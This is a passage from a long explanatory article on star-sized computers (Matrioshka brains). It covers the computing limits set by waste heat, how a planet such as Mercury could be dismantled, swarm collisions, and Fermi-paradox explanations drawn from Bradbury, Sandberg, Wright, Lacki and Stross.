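| 30 au | 72 K | 900 | 7.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.0064 |

Moving the shell from 1 to 4 au takes 16 times the area and roughly doubles the computing rate, and moving it from 1 to 30 au takes 900 times the area for less than six times the rate. For a large shell, the computing rate r is inversely proportional to the temperature T, so it grows as the square root of the distance, while the area grows as the square of the distance. If every square metre weighs the same, the computing rate therefore grows as the fourth root of the mass, and doubling the mass adds about 19 per cent.

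The rule applies only once the shell captures all of the star's light. Before that, each new unit receives unused sunlight, so doubling the number of units at the same distance doubles the computing. Wright finds that a builder with little material should put it as close to the star as the machines can survive. This stage ends soon, because at 1 kilogram per square metre, a complete shell at 1,000 K needs only about a tenth of the Moon's mass. Bradbury's full 10²⁶ kilograms is nearly 15,000 times as much, but a single shell made from it could erase only 13 times as many bits.

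This calculation partly supports Bradbury's remark that dismantling the gas giants would bring only a marginal gain. The four rocky planets could form a shell at about 6.5 au. The whole budget, most of it from the gas giants, contains eight times as much material and would raise the computing rate by about 70 per cent.

There is also a limit to how much computing a larger shell can do. Bradbury expected the last shell to radiate at about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the early universe. Wright's review puts the maximum for a very large shell around the Sun at about 10⁴⁹ operations per second, with the surroundings at about 4 K. To come near that temperature, the shell would have to be almost 10,000 au from the Sun. It would then have close to 100 million times the area of a shell at 1 au but do about 100 times as much computing.

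In 1999, Sandberg looked for the best shell size and arrived at a shell 629 light-hours from the Sun with a temperature of about 6 K, which he considered far too large to be practical. He gave its capacity as 1.2 × 10⁵⁰ erasures per second, but his formula yields about 3.5 × 10⁴⁸.

### Thinner shells and untidy swarms

Builders could also make the shell thinner. For a shell of a given mass, halving the weight per square metre has the same effect as doubling the mass, so it too adds only about 19 per cent. But the possible range of thicknesses is very wide. Jupiter's mass would make a shell at 30 au with about 7.5 kilograms per square metre. Wright calculates that sunlight would blow away anything lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre around a star like the Sun. At that weight, the same mass would stretch to about 2,900 au and erase ten times as many bits. (His review prints 30 au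 for this case too, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, goes further, describing clouds of dust-sized antennas instead of a sheet. The antennas, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would absorb the starlight of a whole galaxy. They might contain microscopic computers, and artificial minds might live in them. Such a cloud could be extremely cold for its mass. Wright objects to very light designs in general because a shell has to do more than catch light. Even a shell that only sheds heat needs material to carry the heat to its surface, and a computer also needs working parts. He therefore thinks temperatures near the minimum are unlikely and considers 100 K or more reasonable.

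A real swarm would also perform somewhat worse than a complete shell. If its units cross the sky at random, some will shade others. With enough units to cover a sphere exactly once, 37 per cent of the light would escape through the gaps. Wright finds that such a swarm works best at about 70 per cent of the complete shell's distance from the star, where the units overlap more and miss less light. With the material of a shell at 1 au, the best random swarm could erase about 9 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, some 28 per cent fewer than the shell. Light and heat escaping through the gaps also help the units to cool, which Wright thinks could recover more than a tenth. Neither the shading nor the cooling changes the fourth-root rule by much.

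### Memory grows faster than speed

The rule concerns how many bits a computer can erase per second, but a builder might care more about how many it can store. Storing a bit takes matter but no power, except for occasional repairs. Doubling the matter can therefore double the storage, at least until its own gravity starts to disturb the swarm. Wright expects that to happen only when the swarm's mass approaches the star's.

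Sandberg takes from Drexler an estimate that ordinary matter can store about one bit per ten atoms, or 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. The denser matter of a white dwarf, the remnant of a star like the Sun, could in theory store 10²⁹ bits in the same space by using different isotopes of carbon. Nuclear matter, found in neutron stars, might reach 10⁴⁰, though Sandberg notes that nobody knows whether stable structures can exist in it. He also sketches a computer made from the solar system's material, excluding the Sun, hydrogen and helium, and estimates that it could store up to 10⁵² bits, or about one bit per atom. At ten atoms per bit, the total would be nearer 10⁵¹.

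Heat prevents such a memory from running at full speed. Sandberg puts the fastest possible switching for molecular machines at about 10¹⁵ times per second, because faster switching would involve enough energy to break chemical bonds. If a cubic centimetre held only 10¹² bits and erased each one that often at room temperature, it would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

Heat also limits a shell at 1 au to speeds far below what its parts could reach. Suppose the shell weighs 1 kilogram per square metre and a hundredth of its mass is memory, at ten atoms per bit. It would have about 1.4 × 10⁴⁶ bits and could erase each one about nine times per second, although molecular parts might switch a trillion times per second. A similar shell at 4 au would have 16 times the memory but could erase each bit only about once per second. A larger shell would therefore be more of an archive, which fits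 Bradbury's expectation that the outer shells would mostly store information.

### Could reversible computing escape the rule?

Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, would remove the main source of heat. Sandberg reports a proof that a reversible machine can carry out any computation using modestly more time and memory. The number and speed of the machine's parts would then limit it, so twice as much matter could do twice as many operations.

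His solar-system computer performs 10⁵¹ operations per second but only 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures, so at most one operation in about 130,000 could erase a bit. The erasure figure follows from the 3 × 10²⁵ watts of usable power he allows it, although the conversion efficiency he gives, around 30 per cent, would provide nearly four times as much. He also sketches a planet-sized diamond computer at 4 K, which he names Zeus, with up to 10⁴⁹ operations and 2.6 × 10³² erasures per second. Zeus could erase a bit only once in about 40 million billion operations.

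Margolus, whose work is the source of the word "computronium", and Lev Levitin showed that a system's energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through per second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) applied such a limit to the extreme case, in which all the mass of a 1-kilogram, 1-litre computer takes part in the computing as energy. This computer could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. That rate is more than 4,000 times the rate at which the whole shell at 1 au could erase bits.

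No design comes near this bound, and Lloyd's computer isn't a practical alternative to a Dyson sphere. It would have a temperature of about a billion degrees and resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. If it had to release its waste heat at that temperature, the Sun's entire output would power only one bit erasure per 10 billion operations. The calculation does show that the fourth-root rule comes from the difficulty of removing heat, since matter itself could compute far faster.

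Reversible computers still produce some heat when they correct errors, because turning several possible wrong states into a single right one erases information. They also produce heat when they take in unpredictable information from the outside world, since they can't undo that input. They therefore still need power and radiators. In his 2020 review, Wright treats r as the rate at which a shell can clear errors from its memory, and suggests that this might lead builders to similar designs.

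The source of the errors then determines how strictly the fourth-root rule applies. According to Sandberg, the chance that heat knocks a bit out of place is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in position. For a molecular bond, E is around 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which makes the exponential factor about 10⁻⁸ at 394 K and 10⁻¹⁶ at 197 K. A reversible computer that moved from 1 to 4 au would have about 100 million times fewer errors from heat, a much larger gain than the doubling that the fourth-root rule allows.

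Sandberg also expects errors unrelated to temperature, from cosmic rays and system faults. Once these dominate, further cooling no longer reduces errors. If they affect a fixed share of operations and clearing them uses up the heat budget, the number of operations is a fixed multiple of r and again grows as the fourth root of the mass. If they are so rare that heat hardly matters, operations grow in proportion to the mass. Nobody has run a reversible computer large enough to show which case is more realistic. The fourth-root rule is therefore solid for ordinary computing but uncertain for reversible computing.

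### Signals slow a larger brain

Enlarging the shell also makes signals take longer to cross it, and reversible computing doesn't remove that delay. Light crosses a shell with a radius of 0.155 au in about two and a half minutes and one at 1 au in nearly 17. At 4 au it takes 67 minutes, and at 30 au more than 8 hours. Bradbury estimated delays of minutes for a single shell and hours to days for a brain with several.

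Signal delay grows with distance, and so with the square root of the shell's mass. Sixteen times the matter doubles the number of bits the shell can erase but makes its signals take four times as long. A problem that splits into independent parts still runs faster on the larger shell, but one that needs many exchanges between distant parts of the shell may run more slowly.

Sandberg measures the effect by counting how many of a computer's cycles pass while a signal crosses it. The number is about one for the human brain, because neurons are slow and the brain is small, and it was about three for the internet of 1999. In his swarm at 1 au, a signal between two distant units takes 660 seconds on average. If the units switch in a trillionth of a second, they complete more than 600 trillion cycles while the signal travels.

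Smaller or faster parts don't solve the problem of delay, and neither does clever wiring. Bradbury cited the computer scientist Paul Vitányi as having shown that the problem remains even if the connections could run through extra dimensions, as long as nothing travels faster than light. Bradbury also pointed out that compact, planet-sized computers filling a solar system would heat one another, and that the material and power needed for shielding and cooling would eventually outweigh the time saved.

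Signal delays matter most for a single mind. Human thought as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds, so Sandberg estimates that an uploaded mind running at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down. One running a thousand times faster would have to fit within 30 kilometres. For a mind running a million times faster, the 11-minute average delay across a shell at 1 au would feel like 21 years.

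Sandberg thinks larger minds might still be possible if they worked in layers, as brains partly do. Small, fast parts would handle most perception and behaviour, and slower parts spread over greater distances would guide them. The delay matters less for a population of separate uploads, because each could live in a small part of the shell. More matter would add room for more uploads, but the limit on heat would leave less power for each.

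## Could a planet be dismantled, and how far is present industry from doing it?

All of these designs need material from the planets, and lifting it against their gravity takes energy. For a small planet, that energy is modest compared with the Sun's output. The work would take much longer than the energy alone suggests, because the builders would also have to make solar collectors, get rid of heat and move the material into new orbits.

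### The energy needed to scatter a planet

Imagine peeling a planet of mass M and radius R in thin layers and carrying each layer far away. When the planet has shrunk to a radius r and a mass m, removing another layer of mass dm takes an energy of Gm dm/r. If the density is the same throughout, m is Mr³/R³ and dm is 3Mr² dr/R³. Adding up all the layers from the surface to the centre gives:

E = ∫ (3GM²r⁴/R⁶) dr = 3GM²/5R

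Physicists call this the planet's gravitational binding energy. The table shows how long the Sun's entire output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts would take to supply it.

| Body | Energy to scatter it | Energy per kilogram | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 1.7 MJ | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 5.4 MJ | 78 minutes |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ J | 7.6 MJ | 3.5 hours |
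| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² J | 32 MJ | 4.7 days |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² J | 38 MJ | 6.8 days |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ J | 390 MJ | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ J | 1,090 MJ | 171 years |

Real planets are denser towards the centre, which raises the figures, by about a tenth for the Earth. Dyson's estimate of 800 years for Jupiter is nearly five times the time in the table, but he rounded the energy to a power of ten and included the time needed to rearrange the material. Bradbury's estimates of 60 years for Saturn and 600 for Jupiter are a little over three times the ideal, which would be consistent with machines that used just under a third of the sunlight to lift material.

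Removing a kilogram of Jupiter takes 200 times as much energy as removing a kilogram of Mercury, which is a good reason to start with the small planets. Strong sunlight is another reason to start with Mercury.

The last column assumes the builders already have a complete Dyson sphere, but they need the planet's material to build one. Without the sphere, they would have only the sunlight that falls on the planet. Mercury intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and even if all of that energy went into lifting material, dismantling the planet would take around 340,000 years. The builders can either accept a slow method or use the first material they remove to collect more power.

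### Dyson's method: spin the planet until it breaks

In a 1966 essay, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Technology*, Dyson suggested slowly dismantling a planet by making it rotate faster and faster until it flew apart. He recalled the idea in Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, an interview recorded in 1998. He proposed using a homopolar generator, a simple electrical machine in which a conductor turns in a magnetic field, as a motor to spin the planet until its equator flew away and it became a disc. He credited the idea to Stapledon, as he had the sphere itself.

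Armagh Planetarium's *Whatever happened to Dyson spheres* describes a way to dismantle a planet like Jupiter by gradually speeding up its rotation. The builders would lay metal grids over the planet, and huge solar-powered satellites above it would apply magnetic fields to the grids. After tens of thousands of years, the planet would spin fast enough to start throwing off material at its equator, and the builders would catch some of it to make solar collectors.

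A planet starts to break apart when its equator moves as fast as a satellite orbiting just above the surface. Jupiter turns once in about 10 hours and would have to turn once in about 3. Spinning a rigid ball of uniform density up to this speed takes a third of its binding energy, and the builders would have to keep supplying energy as the planet shed its outer layers.

Because the method is slow, it needs much less power. Spread over 30,000 years, Jupiter's binding energy comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ watts, or 0.6 per cent of the Sun's output, so the builders could start with a small part of a Dyson sphere.

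Dyson, as Wright quotes him, offered an "existence proof" using "crude and clumsy methods", and did not claim that anyone would use them. He reasoned that if a clumsy method would work, his conclusions would also hold for a more elegant one. His argument supports the claim that physics allows a planet to be taken apart, but it includes no estimate of when any industry could start.

### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

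The best-known fast method comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates what it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. Sandberg had earlier analysed Jupiter brains, in 1999. In the most demanding case with small probes, the launches would use about six hours of the Sun's output, hence the title. Collecting that energy would require a Dyson swarm, which Armstrong and Sandberg planned to build from Mercury, drawing on an unpublished analysis of planetary dismantling by Bradbury.

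The swarm would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Large, light mirrors would focus sunlight on heat engines and perhaps solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a complete sphere at that distance, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. "Eternity in Six Hours" considers a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of stiff struts more likely.

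Their timetable rests on five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to the machines on Mercury.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet.
3. A tenth of the power goes into launching material, for instance with electromagnetic mass drivers. The rest goes into processing it, or is lost.
4. Turning mined material into collectors and putting them in the right orbits takes five years.
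5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

In the first cycle, a square kilometre of solar panels at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Of this, 3 gigawatts reach the machines and 0.3 gigawatts go into launching. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes 9 megajoules, so the launchers send up about 34 kilograms per second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that makes some 680 square kilometres of new collectors, which beam back hundreds of times as much power as the original panels.

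Power therefore rises in five-year steps at first, then grows smoothly and exponentially as later batches overlap. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. During those years, the launchers would have to move about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms per second, less than a hundredth of the rate needed to finish in Bradbury's 11 days.

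### Which assumption matters most

Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works. A simplified version of their model, which uses the average energy needed to lift a kilogram, gives a dismantling time of 33 years. Changing its assumptions one at a time is a way to test their claim.

| Change to the plan | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 33 years |
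| Start with 1 square metre of panels | 45 years |
| A hundredth of the power for launching, instead of a tenth | 52 years |
| A ten-year cycle | 58 years |
| A fifty-year cycle | 220 years |
| No feedback, only the first square kilometre | 190 trillion years |

Large errors in the assumed starting size or efficiency would add only a decade or two to the project. The cycle time has a much greater effect. But the project depends most on the feedback loop, without which it would take thousands of times the present age of the universe.

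Besides collectors that send back power, the loop needs factories, mines and launchers to turn the extra material into more collectors. The cycle stays at five years only if this industry grows as fast as the power does, which in the model means doubling about every eight months for three decades. Growing from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes 55 doublings, or about 275 years if the factories could double only once every five years.

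No existing factory can copy itself, so nobody has measured how fast one could double. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the assumption by supposing, more generally, that people will eventually be able to copy or harness anything that occurs in nature, and that any task a person can do can be automated. Their example of a self-copying machine in nature is the acorn, which they describe as essentially a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Like Bradbury, they also cite NASA's work on self-replicating factories.

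The acorn shows that self-copying is possible, but it is weak evidence about speed on Mercury. An oak makes wood from water and air, in soil that other organisms have prepared. A Mercury factory would have to make metal, electronics and mass drivers from bare rock. The same paper also cites a much slower self-copying space probe, designed by Freitas in 1980, which would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it collected fuel slowly. A solar-powered factory would avoid that delay, but at the probe's pace, 55 doublings would take 27,500 years.

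Armstrong and Sandberg call their approach exploratory engineering, the search for machines that are possible under known physics and that people might plausibly build one day. They admit that it is much easier to judge whether a machine is possible than whether people might build it. They think a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, although it would be expensive and is unlikely to happen. No spacecraft has yet made a soft landing there, and a small mine that relied on parts from Earth would not start the feedback loop. According to Armagh Planetarium, critics have attacked both the short timescale and the general feasibility of Armstrong's proposal.

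### Heat and new orbits

The five assumptions leave out two physical constraints. One is heat, which Leitl raised as an objection to Bradbury. If the nine-tenths of the power not used for launching all became heat on Mercury, and the planet's bare surface radiated it at 1,000 K, the project would take about 120,000 years.

The builders could avoid most of this by processing the material in orbit, where radiators have plenty of room. The launchers would still have to be on the planet. If they lost a tenth of their power as heat, shedding it during the four busiest years would take radiators with nearly 400 times Mercury's surface area. At a kilogram per square metre, those radiators would weigh less than a millionth of the planet. The hard part would be carrying the heat to them from a surface that was being dug away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the hot core as a worry but suggest its heat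 might also help power the work.

Tilting the orbits also takes energy. Anything launched from Mercury starts out in roughly the same plane as the planet, and a swarm in one plane catches only a thin band of the Sun's light. To cover the whole sphere, the collectors need orbits at every angle. Mercury moves at 47 kilometres per second, and turning an orbit through 60 degrees at that speed requires an equal change in velocity. This takes at least 1,100 megajoules per kilogram, more than 100 times the energy needed to leave the planet.

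If the launchers had to supply this energy as well, the 33 years would become about a century. Very light mirrors could instead use the pressure of sunlight to tilt their own orbits. A bare iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could do it in about a year, but a collector weighing 3.92 kilograms per square metre would need around four centuries.

Heat and orbits make 31 years look too optimistic, though they don't rule out a project lasting centuries. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone hoping to live in the finished computer, as Bradbury did, even though it is small in astronomical terms.

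### Finding the right elements

Armstrong and Sandberg's choice of iron mirrors suits Mercury, which they describe as 70 per cent metal and 30 per cent silicate rock. Most of the iron is in the core, so the first collectors might have to use less iron. Mirrors also avoid having to build the whole swarm from solar cells, which need silicon.

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) calculates that a partial sphere at 2.13 au would use 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. That is about 40 per cent of Mercury's mass, and silicate rock is less than half silicon, so most of the silicon would have to come from larger planets. Ian Marius Peters, who studies solar power at the German research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, told pv magazine that the solar system contains enough material and that there are several ways to gather it. But taking apart Venus requires nearly 90 times as much energy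 as taking apart Mercury.

Estimates of the material needed also depend heavily on thickness. *Matrioshka Brain* (Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, 2017), an undergraduate exercise at the University of Leicester, concluded that eleven shells would need more iron than the solar system has outside the Sun. It assumed that each shell was a metre of solid iron, which is 2,000 times as thick as Armstrong and Sandberg's average and far more metal than a solar collector needs.

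### Collisions would destroy an untended swarm

Once in orbit, the collectors would have to avoid colliding indefinitely. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this manageable because suitable arrangements of orbits exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) asked what would happen if the corrections stopped.

If the units of a swarm follow random orbits in a shell about as thick as its distance from the star, each unit will hit another after roughly the orbital period divided by the product of 2π and the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, this is 0.16 years, or about two months.

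The first collisions would quickly cause more. At 30 kilometres per second, each gram of wreckage carries enough energy to shatter about 4,500 grams of a unit with the strength Lacki assumes. One collision can produce hundreds of fragments that can each destroy another unit. In Lacki's simulations, this chain reaction, known as a collisional cascade, breaks up the swarm in a little over two days. The fragments go on colliding until only dust remains.

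Sensible builders would not use random orbits, because any two circular orbits of the same size around the same star cross twice unless they lie in the same plane. To avoid crossings altogether, the units must travel in narrow belts, each at its own distance from the star. Lacki suggests tilting each belt slightly more than the one inside it, so that neighbouring units move in nearly the same direction and any early collisions are gentle.

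This arrangement wastes most of the space in the shell, and a swarm dense enough to catch all the light may need more belts than will fit without crossing. Where belts cross, units have to pass through gaps between the units of the other belt, which is safe only while every unit has working engines and navigation.

Even well-separated belts drift, because the gravity of other planets slowly stretches and tilts their orbits until they cross, and sunlight pushes unevenly on units with different shapes and surfaces. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), a summary of Lacki's work, estimates that Jupiter would wreck an untended swarm in our solar system in several hundred thousand years. Dismantling Jupiter would remove this problem, but the swarm's own gravity would remain. By Lacki's formula, a swarm with the Earth's mass at 1 au disturbs itself in about 330,000 years. One with all of Bradbury's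 material, 17 times as much, would do so in about 20,000 years. A swarm made from half of Mercury, at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would last nearly 3 million years.

Lacki does not really contradict Armstrong and Sandberg, because they answer different questions. A swarm can avoid collisions while its guidance works, but will eventually have them if it is abandoned. A Matrioshka brain would presumably maintain itself, since it would consist of working computers. Lacki imagines self-replicating robots that turn the fragments of broken units into new ones, but expects their repairs to be imperfect. The builders therefore need self-replication to keep working reliably after construction, for as long as they want the computer to last.

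### What would happen to the Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would leave the Earth in the dark. The Earth would still receive the swarm's heat, but at about 630 K the swarm would emit practically no visible light, so plants could not photosynthesize.

The change would also be sudden. In the simplified model of the Mercury plan, the swarm's area almost triples every year near the end, so it would go from blocking 1 per cent of the Sun's light to blocking all of it in about four years.

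A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but it would heat the planet. A complete shell at 2.13 au, black on both sides, would be at about 270 K. Its inner side would radiate about 300 watts per square metre onto the Earth, averaged over the whole surface, in addition to the roughly 240 the Earth now absorbs from the Sun, and the planet would warm by more than 50 degrees.

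Peters looked for a design that avoids this. Solar cells work badly when hot, so he wanted them far from the Sun, with a black outer coating to shed heat into space. At 1 au, a complete sphere could turn at most 25 per cent of the sunlight into electricity. A sphere further out would be cooler but would need much more silicon. As a compromise, he chose the partial sphere at 2.13 au, which would cover 22 per cent of the sky. It would produce 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, 4 per cent of the Sun's output, and warm the Earth by less than 3 K.

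The silicon in this design would be about 0.2 millimetres thick, roughly the same as in an ordinary solar panel. The output would be nearly 800 billion times humanity's present energy use.

Press reports of the study seem to disagree. pv magazine reported that a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would not endanger life, while Universe Today titled its article *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters himself found that life could persist on the Earth only if the sphere were outside its orbit, and that people would still need some way to control the planet's temperature. He compared the 3 K to the warming that the Earth already faces from greenhouse gases, and called the whole project "absurd and comical" at today's scale.

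### How far away is present industry?

Humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, according to an estimate Wright published in 2023 using the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's catalogue of objects in space. Those panels block about 10⁻¹⁹ of the Sun's light. At 20 per cent efficiency, they would generate about 27 megawatts, and their area would have to double 61 times to surround the Sun at the Earth's distance. Satellites launched since then have added to the total, but even a tenfold increase would remove only three or four of those doublings.

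The distance is shorter when measured by power use. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is 44 doublings below the Sun's output. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, which is 53 doublings below the Sun's output. At one doubling every five years, data centres would take about 265 years to reach that level. Most of that growth would have to happen off Earth, because after 22 doublings data centres would use more power than the 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the planet.

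Some proposals are more modest. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* describes a swarm based around Mars that could generate 18.35 terawatts within fifty years. That would match the world's power consumption in 2019, but it is only about one twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output.

Technology companies have begun to propose computers in orbit. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites linked by lasers. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres, and presented this as a first step towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation. If each of a million satellites had 100 kilowatts of power, the total would be 100 gigawatts. That is about twice what the world's data centres used in 2024, but it would have to double 52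 times to match the Sun's output.

Cooling such satellites is harder than cooling a building, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A flat radiator at 300 K sheds about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. It would also need about 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels at 20 per cent efficiency, 37 times the area in Wright's estimate. Both are physically possible, but launching them would be costly. Lifting a kilogram free of the Earth takes at least 63 megajoules, seven times as much as from Mercury, and rockets use far more because they also have to lift their fuel.

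Debris is a danger long before a swarm surrounds the Sun. Lacki considers today's satellite constellations the earliest stage of a swarm around a planet. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978 that collisions in low orbit could set off a cascade of further collisions, and Lacki notes that large constellations and anti-satellite missile tests have increased the risk. Air resistance clears fragments from the lowest orbits around Earth, but it would not do so around the Sun.

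Orbital data centres would give engineers practice with power, cooling and traffic control in space. Mercury's collectors would make it easier to build more collectors, but adding satellites does not make the next ones easier to build as long as their parts come from factories on Earth. The rapid growth in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins only when machines on another world can make most of their own parts. Nobody has yet made even a solar panel from material mined beyond Earth.

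## If star-sized computers are possible, why do we see none?

Humanity has barely begun to build the industry a Matrioshka brain would need, but other civilisations could have started before the Earth existed. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and a ship moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about ten million years. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked colleagues over lunch why, then, nobody has visited, a question now known as the Fermi paradox. Star-sized computers make the paradox harder to resolve, because their waste heat would reveal even a civilisation that never travelled.

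Lacki offers two simple explanations for why the sky looks natural. Either it is easy to engineer large parts of the cosmos and we are probably alone, or it is difficult or impossible and there may be many civilisations too small for us to notice. Anyone who thinks that star-sized computers are possible, attractive and common needs another explanation.

### The novel's answer: large minds stay at home

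Stross (2005) gives his explanation in the "Nightfall" chapter of *Accelerando*. In it, a crew of uploads is travelling between the stars in a ship the size of a soft-drink can. They have found an alien device, which they call a router, orbiting a brown dwarf (an object too small to shine as a star) three light-years from home. The router is part of a network of self-copying machines that has spread among the galaxy's brown dwarfs and connects them by wormholes. One of the crew, Boris, refuses to go through. He reasons that if the network exists and no alien has ever used it to visit Earth, something must be stopping them. The others transmit copies of themselves and arrive inside an alien Matrioshka brain.

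This brain is half a light-hour across, a little under four times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It has 400 times the Earth's mass, or about nine-tenths of the combined mass of the Sun's planets. Its largest parts are roughly the size of a fist. It once surrounded a star but now floats a third of a light-year from a close pair of stars, and lasers as big as Jupiter beam power to it. The builders seem to be gone. Corporations that own themselves now run it and use conscious beings as currency, while parasites scavenge the remains.

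Two of the crew explain why nobody from a Matrioshka brain has visited. Pierre has learned that bandwidth and matter are the scarce resources. A mind that moved away would take a long time to catch up with events in the brain, so these minds talk to each other over long distances but rarely leave. Su Ang adds that the builders became too big and complex to travel. She suspects that most tool-using species eventually make the most of the computing resources in their own system.

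The point about bandwidth is sound, at least for a mind that fills the whole machine. By the estimate given earlier, a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun could hold about 10⁴⁶ bits. Sending them over a link that carries 10¹⁵ bits per second would take more than 10²³ years, and even a billion billion such links in parallel would take hundreds of thousands of years.

But a mind could stay where it is and launch simple machines that copy themselves and gather matter, which Pierre lists as one of the two things in short supply. The router network proves that somebody in this fictional galaxy has already sent self-copying machines from star to star. The chapter doesn't explain why no faction uses the same method for mining.

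There is a better reason in physics for the novel's minds to stay at home. Because of the fourth-root rule, bringing more matter home would add little to a brain that already captures all of its star's light. The same matter would be far more useful around another star, where it could use new starlight, but signals between the two brains would take years, so the second brain would mostly benefit whoever lived in it. A mind that cared only about its own thinking might therefore stay at home, but a single faction that wanted more minds like itself would be enough to fill the galaxy. Lacki, citing Michael Hart's 1975 argument, finds it unbelievable that a ban on expansion could last for billions of years across many unrelated alien societies. A preference for staying at home would have to be just as universal.

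The other part of the novel's answer is extinction. Amber, who leads the expedition, guesses that the corporations used up the people who created them, though she and Pierre admit that they are speculating. But the machine is still running, so its builders' extinction would not hide it. The crew's robotic cat estimates that it is about 16 light-years from Earth. If it used as much power as the Sun emits, it would have a temperature of about 290 K. Seen from Earth, it would be thousands of times brighter than the faintest sources detected by IRAS, a satellite that mapped the infrared sky in 1983. IRAS could have detected it even at a thousandth of that power. Astronomers know of no such object that close to us.

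### Bradbury's answer: they are the dark matter

Bradbury suggested that Matrioshka brains are common and that astronomers had already detected their gravity. Visible stars and gas have too little mass to hold galaxies together, and astronomers call the missing mass dark matter. Bradbury thought it might consist of Matrioshka brains too cold for anyone to have noticed their heat.

This suggestion was reasonable in the late 1990s, when astronomers were testing whether dark matter consisted of dark, compact objects in the outer galaxy. They looked for microlensing, which happens when a massive object passes in front of a distant star. The object's gravity bends the star's light and makes the star look brighter for weeks or months. The MACHO project monitored 11.9 million stars in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, for 5.7 years. In 2000 it reported 13 to 17 such events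 and estimated from them that about a fifth of the dark matter around the Milky Way might be objects of roughly half the Sun's mass, which is about the mass enclosed stars would have.

Later surveys contradicted this estimate. In 2007 astronomers on the EROS-2 survey reported one event, where they would have expected about 39 if such objects made up all the dark matter. In 2024 astronomers on the OGLE survey published 20 years of observations of nearly 80 million stars. They had found 13 events, all of which ordinary stars could explain, and concluded that objects between about 0.0002 and 6 solar masses make up at most 1 per cent of the dark matter.

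A very large brain could escape these limits. An object with the Sun's mass, partway to the Large Magellanic Cloud, makes a star behind it look brighter by bending light that passes within about 10 au of the object. An opaque shell much wider than that would block that light, so the star would disappear instead. But if the dark matter consisted of shells as wide as Neptune's orbit, several hundred of OGLE's stars would be hidden at any moment, each for about a year. No survey has reported anything like this.

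Cosmology provides the strongest objection to the idea that dark matter is made of Matrioshka brains. The amounts of hydrogen, deuterium and helium left over from the first minutes of the universe, and the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, show that ordinary matter is only about a sixth of all matter. The microwave background also shows that dark matter existed when the universe was less than 400,000 years old, before any stars had formed. Matrioshka brains are made of ordinary matter and need stars, so they can't be more than a small part of the dark matter.

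### Would they move to the cold outer galaxy?

In 2006 Bradbury and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed another answer in *Galactic gradients, postbiological evolution and the apparent failure of SETI* (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence). They assumed that advanced civilisations obey known physics and eventually come to value information processing above most other things. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the Milky Way gets colder towards its edge. Bradbury and Ćirković therefore expected such civilisations to migrate outwards as their computing power grew, for chemical as well as thermal reasons, and considered the outer disc of the galaxy the best place to search.

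This would explain why searches near the Sun have found nothing, but the thermal benefit is tiny for a computer that runs on starlight. Its own star determines almost all of its temperature, because the surroundings, at about 4 K near the Sun, add heat only in proportion to the fourth power of their temperature. A shell at 100 K that moved from the Sun's neighborhood to perfectly dark space would cool by less than one part in a million. To gain much, a shell would have to be within a few degrees of the temperature of its surroundings, which would require a radius of thousands of au. Even then, moving from 4 K surroundings to the 2.7 K of the microwave background would increase its computing by at most about half.

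The argument works better for a civilisation that has stored its fuel and uses it slowly. Its machines could run almost as cold as the space around them, so a colder location would help.

### Would they wait for a colder universe?

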